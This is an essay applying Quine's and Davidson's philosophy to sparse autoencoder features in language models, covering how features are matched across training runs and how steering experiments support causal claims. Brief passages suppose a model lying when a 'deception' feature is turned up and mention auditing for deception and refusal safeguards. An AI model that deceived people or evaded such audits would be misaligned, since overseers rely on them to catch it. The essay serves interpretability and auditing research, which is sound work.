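The botanist could say what the plants had in common. A claim of sharing is harder to restate when the speaker can't say what is shared, and van Inwagen (2004), in *A Theory of Properties*, thinks it is impossible without properties or something a nominalist would find just as objectionable. His example is "Spiders share some of the anatomical features of insects." Taken at face value, it means that there is an x such that x is an anatomical feature, insects have x, and spiders have x. It follows that there are anatomical features, and he can't see what they would be if not properties.

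This is a more serious challenge than McX's red houses. Devitt thinks there is nothing to explain about how two things can both be red, but he doesn't dismiss arguments from sentences like this one. He notes that such arguments are why Quine was not a nominalist.

Van Inwagen requires that a paraphrase leave us able to explain why every argument that was obviously valid before is valid. To show why, he imagines a nominalist who suggests "spiders are like insects in some anatomically relevant ways". This replaces features with ways of being alike, which are just as abstract. She could insist that "is like ... in some anatomically relevant ways" is a single predicate with no inner structure, as Quine says of "for the sake of". But then she can't explain some obviously valid arguments. For example, if any two female spiders of the same species are alike in all anatomically relevant ways, then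 an insect that is like one of them in some such way is also like the other in some such way. She can't explain why this follows if "in all anatomically relevant ways" and "in some anatomically relevant ways" are unrelated predicates.

Quine would let x range over classes of animals. Van Inwagen doubts that classes are less problematic than properties in any way that matters, though he doesn't argue the point at length. The problem with classes here is that we need to know which ones are anatomical. The class of animals that live in Belgium includes some spiders and some insects, but it isn't the kind of class the biologist meant.

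Himelright, in *Paraphrasing Away Properties with Pluriverse Counterfactuals*, considers replacing properties with written phrases. Instead of having the property of having a prosoma (a spider's combined head and thorax), an animal would satisfy the phrase "x has a prosoma". Arguments restated this way stay valid. But biologists haven't discovered every anatomical property, and some are probably too complicated for anyone to write down, so there are too few phrases. Himelright's own solution is to describe a scenario in which every such phrase exists and ask what would be true in it. Restating "the two models share some features" as "some label fits directions in both models" would run into the same shortage, because models may well share features that nobody has labelled.

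We can say this without labels: there is a direction x in the first model and a direction y in the second such that x and y match, where matching might mean firing on the same texts. This works even if nobody knows what the texts have in common. It has no good equivalent for spiders and insects. We could compare their exoskeletons, but they also share the anatomical feature of having no backbone, which isn't a part of either animal.

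The restatement can still fail van Inwagen's requirement. Suppose that models A and B share all their features, and that model C shares some of its features with A. It seems to follow that C shares some features with B. The restated inference is valid only if two directions that match a third always match each other. They do if matching means firing on exactly the same texts, but directions from different models will hardly ever do that, so researchers settle for a high degree of overlap. Suppose a direction in C fires on texts 1 to 10, one in A on texts 4 to 13, and one in B on texts 7 to 16. If seven texts in common count as a match, the direction in A matches both of the others, but those two have only four texts in common and don't match each other. If these are the models' only directions, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

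A believer in properties can reply that the argument about the models was valid, and that the restatement loses something by blocking it. But blocking it seems to be an advantage. The studies of matching measure a degree of overlap, and overlap in one pair of models doesn't guarantee overlap in another, so a researcher who has only that evidence shouldn't draw the conclusion about B and C.

The restatement fails for features that no model has, as in the claim that some features of deceptive text are missing from every current model. The variable has no directions to range over. We could let it range over functions from texts to numbers, as Garg and colleagues do, but the claim would then be trivial, because almost any function we could define is missing from every model. Someone who makes the claim means the functions that matter for recognising deception, but has no list of them. In this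 case, van Inwagen's argument is about as strong for models as it is for spiders.

### Quantifying over predicates

Van Inwagen and Quine assume that a variable takes the place of a name. Sentences like "she is something he is not, namely patient" suggest that it can also take the place of an adjective, and logicians can write them as "there is an F such that she is F and he is not F". Wilfrid Sellars in 1960, and Arthur Prior in a 1971 book, argued that such sentences needn't be about properties. One argument is that "the rose is something" follows from "the rose is red" and is less specific. If we can say that the rose is red without believing in redness, it would be odd to need that belief to say something weaker.

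Van Inwagen concedes that his argument fails if this kind of quantification makes sense, but he denies that it does, for reasons he takes from Quine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine held that predicates don't name anything, so a variable shouldn't take the place of a predicate. Someone who writes "there is an F" must mean that there is a class with certain members, and should say so. Quine called talking about classes in this way without saying so "set theory in sheep's clothing". On his view, "the rose is something" doesn't follow from "the rose is red" by logic alone, since it also requires that there be a class of red things.

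In 1984, George Boolos gave an influential answer based on plurals. "Some critics admire only one another" can't be expressed with variables that range over critics one at a time. Quine would bring in a class of critics, but Boolos thought the sentence was about the critics and nothing else. He had a good reason not to treat plurals as disguised talk of classes, because we can sensibly speak of all the classes that are not members of themselves, yet Russell's contradiction shows that there is no class of them.

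Claims about rarity can be restated using plurals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes predicates that are true of each of several things from predicates that are true of them only together. For example, people who believe that only particles exist can say that some particles are arranged in the shape of a chair, although no single particle is. Similarly, we can say that the humble people are few among people, and that the entries labelled "deception" are few among the entries, without mentioning a class. This weakens Quine's case that "humility is rare" requires a class, but we have to accept "are few among" as a predicate without explaining it in terms of classes.

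Plurals alone don't cover relations, and a pairing of the entries in two dictionaries is a relation. In 2001, Agustín Rayo and Stephen Yablo proposed an extension that also covers relations. Some metaphysicians now treat quantification into predicate position as basic, something one learns by using it and not by translating it into talk of classes or properties. Daniel Nolan has suggested using it to explain what it is to instantiate a property, but Himelright doubts that anyone could understand sentences that quantify this way without already understanding "instantiates". Quine's charge is convincing against someone who explains "there is an F" by means of classes, but much less so against someone who refuses to explain it. Someone who refuses, though, has little to offer a reader who finds the notation unintelligible.

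"There is an F such that each model has a direction that fires on exactly the texts that are F" appeals to researchers because it names no property and needs no label. But it doesn't remove the difficulty about features that no model has. "There is an F such that no direction in any model fires on exactly the texts that are F" is as trivial as the version with functions, because F could be any condition on texts, so the researcher still has to say which conditions count.

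## Deciding when two features are the same

Anyone who counts features, or looks for one model's feature in another model, must be able to tell whether they have found one feature or two. Quine makes a similar demand of every kind of thing that people claim exists, under the slogan "no entity without identity". In *On the Individuation of Attributes* (1975), he argues that we have an acceptable notion of a kind of object only if we have an acceptable rule for when objects of that kind are the same.

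Classes have a clear standard of identity, since two classes are the same if they have the same members. A favourite example of Quine's assumes that every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart. The class of creatures with hearts is then the same as the class of creatures with kidneys, under a different description. This rule works only if we can tell the members apart, which is rarely difficult with animals.

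People who believe in properties can't use this rule, because they think having a heart and having kidneys are different properties. They could say that two predicates stand for the same property if they have the same meaning, but Quine thinks nobody has explained sameness of meaning clearly enough. They could also require the predicates to be true of the same things in every possible situation. That separates the two properties, since a creature could have only one of the organs, but Quine finds talk of possibility no clearer than talk of meaning. Another suggestion is that properties are the same if they belong to all the same classes. This is true but useless, because we can't tell classes of properties apart until we can tell the properties apart.

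Interpretability researchers often report how many features they found or that two features match, and such claims require a rule for when two features are the same. People can discuss accents and smells without such a rule, and nobody concludes that there are no accents. But a linguist who reported that a city has exactly 14 accents would need to give a rule for when two accents are the same.

### Three tests

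The toy model had three directions, u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6). The number of features we count among them depends on which of three tests we use.

The strictest test counts two features as the same only if their directions are exactly the same, in the same layer of the same model. By this test, u, v and w are three features. The rule is clear enough that Quine could not object to it. But two autoencoders trained separately will practically never produce exactly the same list of numbers, so researchers using this test could not expect to find the same feature twice.

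Most studies therefore use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Researchers choose a cutoff and treat two directions as the same feature if their cosine is above it. In the toy model, the cosine is 0.8 for u and w, 0.6 for w and v, and 0 for u and v. With a cutoff of 0.5, u matches w and w matches v, but u doesn't match v.

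Similarity above a cutoff can't be identity, because identity is transitive. If the Morning Star is Venus and Venus is the Evening Star, then the Morning Star is the Evening Star. A higher cutoff would solve the problem for these three directions, but not in general. At 0.7, a common choice, two directions can match if the angle between them is up to about 45 degrees. Two directions on opposite sides of a third could therefore both match it and be at right angles to each other.

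The remaining test is whether two directions fire at the same positions. All three directions fire at t1, t2 and t3, so by this test they are one feature. If we require exactly the same positions, the test is transitive, because it applies Quine's rule for classes to positions. But it can't distinguish u from v, even though changing u affects the model differently from changing v. The result also depends on which texts we use, since at a fifth position with the activation (1, 0), u would fire and v wouldn't.

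| Test | u and w | w and v | u and v | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Different | Different | Different | 3 |
| Cosine above 0.5 | Same | Same | Different | No consistent answer |
| Fire at the same positions | Same | Same | Same | 1 |

When directions come from different dictionaries, researchers usually treat them as the same feature if their strengths are highly correlated. Transitivity then fails again, as in the example of three models that share features. A cutoff might still do little harm if real directions fell into tight, well-separated clusters, so that almost every pair was either very similar or not similar at all. Experiments could test whether they do.

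### Training twice on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 dictionary entries. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with exactly one entry in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it separately on the reading sides and the writing sides, and counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

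Only 42% of the entries were shared. The cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low, and the cutoff separated them. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared only 30% of their entries.

Many of the entries without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865 for predicting where the entry fired. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 to it and fired on something else. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably never have found this feature.

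Deciding whether two features are the same matters when auditors compare versions of a model. Suppose an auditor finds an entry labelled "deception", the developer updates the model, and a newly trained autoencoder has no matching entry. The auditor can't conclude that the update removed anything, because the entry might have disappeared even if the model had stayed the same.

Whether two autoencoders find the same features also depends on how much data they were trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations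 nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that two autoencoders have found the same features.

### Unstable features

These percentages describe whole dictionaries, but someone making a claim about one feature wants to know whether that feature would reappear in another training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

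Unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. The labels of unstable features also tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

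More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made a bigger difference. Fewer than 1% of features were unstable in the standard version, which penalises the sum of the features' strengths, but it rebuilt activations less accurately than the main version, which allows exactly 64 features to be active at once.

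Together, the unstable directions occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and roughly the same part in every run. Adding a fourth direction, x = (−0.6, 0.8), to the toy model shows how this might happen. One dictionary might contain u and v, and rebuild the activation (2, 2) exactly as 2u + 2v. Another might contain w and x, and rebuild it exactly as 2.8w + 0.4x. With a cutoff of 0.9, neither direction in the first dictionary matches either direction in the second, but both pairs span the same plane.

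Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 80 features that could point in any direction and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but they recovered the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

Perhaps researchers should talk about subspaces instead of directions. That works for a plane, which Quine would accept as an entity because it is a class of points. But in GPT-2 the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, and a space that large would not correspond to a label like "French text". The spaces from different runs are also only approximately the same, so comparing them needs a cutoff too.

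A high cosine might also mislead in a crowded part of the space, where a direction could match a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using three autoencoders trained on Pythia 70M from different starting points. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, stable features tended to be more crowded than unstable ones. Given one of each chosen at random, the stable feature was the more crowded about 82% of the time.

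The matches seem genuine. For features that counted as stable, the median correlation between a feature's strengths and those of its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. When the researchers randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. In these models, the cosine test and the firing test mostly agreed about stable features, even though the tests are logically distinct. However, all the runs used the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

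### Splitting and absorption

Researchers also get different features when they change the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. They concluded that simply training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce one.

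One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features from a larger dictionary and check whether it then reconstructs the model's activations better. In GPT-2, some of the added features did improve the reconstruction. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in a dictionary half that size had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary was missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

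Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken down by training a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. It rebuilt a direction for Albert Einstein from directions for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E, but it explained only about 55% of the variation across all the directions. Grindrod calls the case against canonical features somewhat preliminary, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models.

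Splitting is a well-known effect of increasing a dictionary's size. In an example Leask and colleagues take from earlier work, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. By the firing test, none of the three is the original feature, because each fires at only some of the positions where the original fired. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so the phrase "the feature split" can wrongly suggest that the model changed.

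Absorption is harder to notice, because the label can stay the same. Grindrod describes a dictionary with a feature for the name "Lily". The autoencoder can then keep fewer features active if its feature for women's names doesn't fire on "Lily". Someone who reads the top examples will probably still label that feature "women's names". A direction in another dictionary may have the same label but fire on every woman's name, including "Lily". The two could have a high cosine similarity and still differ on whether they fire on the texts an auditor cares about.

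Features can also combine, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues imagine a small dictionary with features for three colours and three shapes, which needs two active features to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one active feature. The pressure to use few features therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", although most people would consider the two simpler features more basic.

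### Are there true features to find?

One interpretation is that each model has a true set of features, which autoencoders have so far found only in part. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends a version of this view. It proves that if its hypothesis about activations is right and texts are varied enough, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with as few active features. The true features would then be unique apart from the order in which we list them. It also proves that, under further conditions, smaller dictionaries should recover the features that occur most often, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

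The experiments mostly agree with this prediction. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cutoff of 0.7. In a separate test, pairs of 16,384-entry dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions. In one case of splitting, a feature for the prefix "a" became harder to find as the dictionaries grew, then easier again in the largest ones. This didn't happen when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest, so setting the limit on simultaneous features too low may cause some splitting.

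As the paper says, none of this proves that the true features exist. The matching is also less strict than it sounds, because the experimenters compared each 4,096-entry dictionary with each larger one separately. If a direction has matches in two of the larger dictionaries, those matches need not match each other.

Even under the theory, people can disagree about which test of sameness to use. Suppose one feature fires whenever a text is about food, and another fires only when it is about potatoes, so the potato feature never fires alone. Let their directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let a text have food at strength 2 and potatoes at strength 1, which makes the activation (2, 1). We could also give potatoes the direction (−2, 1) and raise the strength of food to 4. The activation is still 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−2, 1) = (2, 1). Both features still fire on exactly the same texts, but the two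 candidate directions for potatoes have a cosine of only about 0.45. The theory treats the two descriptions as equivalent, which in effect favors the firing test over the cosine test in such cases.

Williams and colleagues instead reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. On their view, splitting is a problem only for someone who expects a single correct decomposition, and researchers should choose the dictionary that is most useful for explaining, predicting or changing the behaviour they are studying.

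This fits splitting well, since we might want one base64 feature for some purposes and three for others. It fits the experiments with random starting points less well. Biologists choose between organs and cells for a reason, but Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries had the same size, data and purpose, and nobody chose the differences between them. Williams and colleagues could reply that the dictionaries are equally legitimate, but they would still have to explain why half the features in GPT-2 reappear almost every time.

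One explanation that fits the theory of atomic features is that the stable features are the common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features fire, on average, more than twice as often as unstable ones. When they trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so stability seems to reflect something the model learned. But a feature can appear in every run without being basic. If the pressure to use few features favours "blue square" in one run, it may do so in all of them.

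A more direct test would be to train several very large dictionaries from different starting points, with enough active features, and see whether the unstable share approaches zero. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, which counts against the atomic theory, although they didn't adjust the number of active features for each size. For now, the evidence seems to support a large stable core more strongly than a complete list of true features.

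### Can we count features?

Grindrod needs features to be countable for a different reason. He defends a form of holism on which a language model represents a word's meaning by its place in a whole network, given by how close it is to other words. He thinks features can join the network alongside words. But features are directions in a continuous space, and there is always another direction between any two. If every direction counts as a feature, there are infinitely many, and he finds it hard to see how they could be separate points in a network.

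He answers that most of the directions in between mean nothing. We shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning, or between those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. He concludes that we should treat the space as at least partly made up of separate meanings, and that holism remains tenable as long as we can.

This is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but the direction halfway between "blue" and "square" is a natural candidate for "blue square". The network also needs a rule for when two directions are the same point, which is what Quine demanded. It would need one however many points it had, and mathematicians have no trouble with networks that have infinitely many. Stable features come fairly close to meeting Quine's demand, since they have clear counterparts from one run to the next. Where an autoencoder would have worked just as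 well with its directions rotated, there may be no fact about how many features there are.

### What to report

A claim that two features are the same is incomplete unless the writer gives the test, the cutoff, and the dictionary or dictionaries involved. If the test is about firing, the writer also needs to say which texts they used. Cutoffs vary. Leask and colleagues used a cosine of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, which allows an angle of up to 66 degrees. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable features are across random starting points whenever researchers report how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations. They also advise researchers to present their features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

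A paper could report, "Entry 4,021 in our 16,384-entry dictionary for layer 20 has a counterpart in eight of the nine dictionaries we trained from other starting points. A counterpart is an entry whose writing side has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of entry 4,021." This claim can replace "we found the same French feature every time". Its variables range over dictionaries, their entries and numbers, and we know when two dictionaries, two entries or two numbers are the same. The claim doesn't imply that the eight counterparts match one another, so it can be true even though similarity isn't transitive.

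## Stating what an intervention on a feature caused

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers usually change the feature while the model is running and watch the output. They report the result as a causal claim, such as "turning up the French feature made the model write French". Such claims are harder for a follower of Quine than claims about where a feature fires. When researchers say "the direction fires on French text", they are comparing the positions that two predicates are true of. The causal claim seems to imply that the model wrote French because the feature was a feature for French, rather than because of something else that was true of the feature.

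### Adding, fixing, removing and swapping

Most interventions are of four kinds, and each amounts to adding a list of numbers to an activation. We can try them on the toy model at position t1, where the activation is (2, 2). The model predicts a French word if its score, four times the first number minus 2, is positive.

| Intervention at t1 | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 6 |
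| Add one copy of u | (3, 2) | 10 |
| Fix the strength along u at 5 | (5, 2) | 18 |
| Remove u | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Swap u for v | (0, 4) | −2 |

Adding a direction u raises its strength by a set amount, whatever the strength was before. Fixing, which researchers usually call clamping, sets the strength to a chosen value, so the amount added depends on the starting strength. To fix the strength at 5, we add three copies of u if it starts at 2 and subtract two copies if it starts at 7. Removing a direction means fixing its strength at zero, and swapping means removing one direction and adding another in its place. Some researchers instead swap whole activations, replacing one with an activation from a different run.

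To fix the strength of one dictionary entry in a sparse autoencoder, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first compute the strengths of all the entries and record the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. They then overwrite the one strength, rebuild the activation from the edited list, and add the recorded part back. The other terms cancel, so the result is the original activation plus the entry's writing direction times the difference between the new strength and the old one.

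### Bridges, bugs and state capitals

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known intervention, which used Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained a dictionary of about 34 million entries on the model's middle layer. One entry fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed its strength at ten times the highest value they had recorded, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

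Their experiments with computer code are less famous but more precise. An entry in a smaller dictionary fired on mistakes such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Fixing it at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for code that contained no error. When the code did contain an error, fixing the entry at minus five times its maximum made the model produce the output that the code would have given without the error. Another entry fired on functions that add numbers. With that entry fixed at five times its maximum, the model was given a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and it output 3 with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

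Templeton and colleagues had chosen the labels using only texts where the entries fired, and they intervened where the entries were inactive. The interventions therefore tested the labels on cases that hadn't been used to choose them, and in these examples the predictions based on the labels were right.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the model used an internal representation of Texas to reach its answer, and it answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced that representation with one of California. *MicroLens* reports the same effect in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers. A tool that translates activations into a ranked list of words placed "Texas" second at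 the word "Dallas" in layer 21. Swapping Texas for California there changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same swap at another point in the computation made the model name a state instead of its capital.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with single neurons in place of dictionary entries. An automatic search found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Turning down the "Texas" group led the model to answer with the capitals of other states. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer.

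*ADAG* (2026) reports less dramatic probabilities for the same question and model but different groups of components. After a group labelled "Dallas Texas" was steered, the model still gave "Austin" a probability of 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Steering a group labelled "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%, and steering most of the other groups had about the same result. But steering the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. "Austin" may have remained the most likely answer after the first intervention because other parts of the model carried the same information. If so, a weak effect doesn't prove that a component normally does little.

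### The cause as an event

The reading closest to Quine begins with one run of the model. On particular chips at a particular time, the activation at "Dallas" changed, and shortly afterwards the model produced "Sacramento". The claim is that the first event caused the second.

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked out the logic of causal claims in his 1967 paper "Causal Relations". He took events to be particular things with dates. "The short circuit caused the fire" then means that there is an x and there is a y such that x was a short circuit, y was a fire, and x caused y. We can likewise say that there is an x and there is a y such that x was a replacement of one direction by another at the word "Dallas", y was the model's output of "Sacramento", and x caused y. The variables range over events. The sentence also mentions two directions, which are lists of numbers, but it names no property.

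Quine would have asked when two events are the same. Davidson proposed in 1969 that events are the same if they have the same causes and the same effects. Quine objected that this is circular, because causes and effects are themselves events. In 1985 he suggested that events are the same if they occupy the same stretch of space and time, and Davidson came to agree. By this standard, changing an activation and overwriting certain numbers in a chip's memory are the same event under two descriptions.

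The word "caused" also fits Quine's logic better than "because" does. Quine recommends a strict notation for stating scientific theories, which builds long sentences out of short ones using only elementary logic. He excludes "because" from it, since "because" joins two sentences into one whose truth depends on more than whether each of them is true. Davidson analyses "caused" as a predicate true of pairs of events, as "heavier than" is true of pairs of stones, so it does not join sentences. Quine might still have wanted something more informative, since he thought science favours "definite mechanisms, assumed or discovered, over unqualified causality".

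Researchers rarely care about one run, so they generalise: for every run x, if x starts from one of these prompts and we make this swap in x, then the model answers "Sacramento" in x. This claim doesn't cover other prompts. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. If changing a layer's activation changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers may conclude only that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention would work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

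It also helps to write out the quantifiers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automated version of the Dallas experiment that covers the other 49 states. For each state, the procedure removes that state's features, amplifies the features for Texas, and checks whether the model now answers "Austin". A state counts as a success if at least one variant of the procedure works. So "the swap works for Ohio" means that there is a variant that produces "Austin" from the Ohio prompt. Even if all 49 states were successes, there might be no single variant that worked for all of them.

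### Green pears

One event can be described in many ways. The change at "Dallas" was a swap of Texas for California, a change to a long list of numbers, and perhaps the first intervention somebody ran that afternoon. If the change caused the model to answer "Sacramento", that claim stays true whichever accurate description of the change we use.

Davidson accepted consequences of this kind. In a 1963 paper he imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of the *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. It follows that the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, which is true but useless as an explanation.

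On this view, causal claims about features are too easy to establish. Suppose that turning up a feature labelled "deception" makes a model lie. "Turning up the deception feature caused the lie" is then true as long as we use those words to pick out that event, even if the label is badly wrong. But an auditor who reads the sentence wants to know whether the lie had anything to do with deception, or whether any large change to that layer's activations would have had the same result.

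The philosopher Ted Honderich raised a general version of this worry in 1982. Someone puts some pears on a scale, and the pointer moves to two pounds. The pointer moves because of the pears' weight, not because they are green. Honderich thought that an account of causation has to distinguish the aspects of a cause that are relevant to its effect from those that aren't. Jaegwon Kim raised the problem for Davidson's theory of the mind, which holds that every mental event is also a physical event, but that only physical descriptions appear in strict laws. Kim granted that mental events have effects, but argued that, on this theory, an event's being a decision or a pain makes no difference to what it causes.

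Davidson answered in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation relates two events and doesn't involve a third item, the aspect in virtue of which one causes the other. Describing an event differently doesn't change its consequences, just as naming the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause" didn't change what followed from it. The description does affect how well a causal statement explains, because only some descriptions connect an event to laws. He added that mental differences can still make a difference to what happens, because two events can't differ mentally without also differing physically. Kim found this much too weak, since the physical difference alone might account for what happens.

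A follower of Quine can agree with Davidson about causation and still accept most of what Honderich wants to say. Things that weigh two pounds move a scale's pointer to two pounds whatever colour they are, and green things of other weights don't. These generalisations use "green" and "weighs two pounds" only as predicates. So we can read "The weight mattered and the colour didn't" as a comparison between generalisations, without assuming that there is an entity called greenness that had no effect.

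In the toy model, adding u at t4 changes the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This moves it along u, but also increases its length from 0 to 1. To find out which description matters, we can add v instead, which gives (0, 1). The length is again 1, but the score is still −2, so making the activation longer isn't enough to produce a French word. For a real model, a natural control is to change the activation by the same amount in several random directions. If those changes also make the model lie, the label "deception" explains little.

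The comparison works only if we have cases that fit one description but not another. If every green pear that anyone ever weighed happened to weigh two pounds, then "green pears move the pointer to two pounds" would be true without exception, even though the colour had no effect on the pointer. We would like to say that a heavier green pear *would have* moved the pointer further, but that is a claim about what would have happened, and Quine distrusted such claims.

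### Features that fire together but act differently

The directions u and v fire at the same three positions in the text we have looked at, so we can't distinguish them by where they fire. But adding u at t4 raises the score from −2 to 2, which makes the model predict a French word, while adding v there doesn't change the score.

Someone who believes in properties can easily explain this. Even if exactly the same animals have hearts as have kidneys, only the property of having a heart explains why blood circulates. In the same way, u and v might stand for different properties of the same three positions, and only one of those properties might affect what the model predicts. Someone who thinks there is nothing more to a predicate than the things it is true of needs another explanation.

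Real models contain something close to this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding a direction for a concept, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. One method trains a probe to distinguish passages that express the concept from passages that don't. Another subtracts the average activation on the second set of passages from the average on the first. Each method got a detection score, roughly the chance that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. The researchers also added each direction to the model's activations while the model followed unrelated instructions. A language model then graded the answers for whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2, and is zero if any of the three grades is zero.

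| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder entry with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first two methods detect concepts equally well, but one steers more than twice as well as the other. They may not make the same mistakes, so they don't match u and v exactly. In the two rows for autoencoder entries, choosing entries that were much better at detecting the concept did not improve steering.

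Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, think this is because the features that detect something in the input are mostly different from the ones that steer the output. For each feature, they translated its direction directly into the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 words it promotes most. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating words that are on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely a word on the list becomes when they turn the feature up after the neutral opening "In my experience,". They scored 6,800 features in two Gemma 2 models, and few had high scores of both kinds. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round.

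A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up a little had no noticeable effect, and turning it up a lot produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Someone choosing features by the words that activate them would have picked the first feature over the second.

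Discarding features with low output scores raised the steering score on AxBench from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues report a larger, nearly threefold improvement, but they measure it against the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Some of that improvement must come from other differences between the two studies, such as the choice of instructions.

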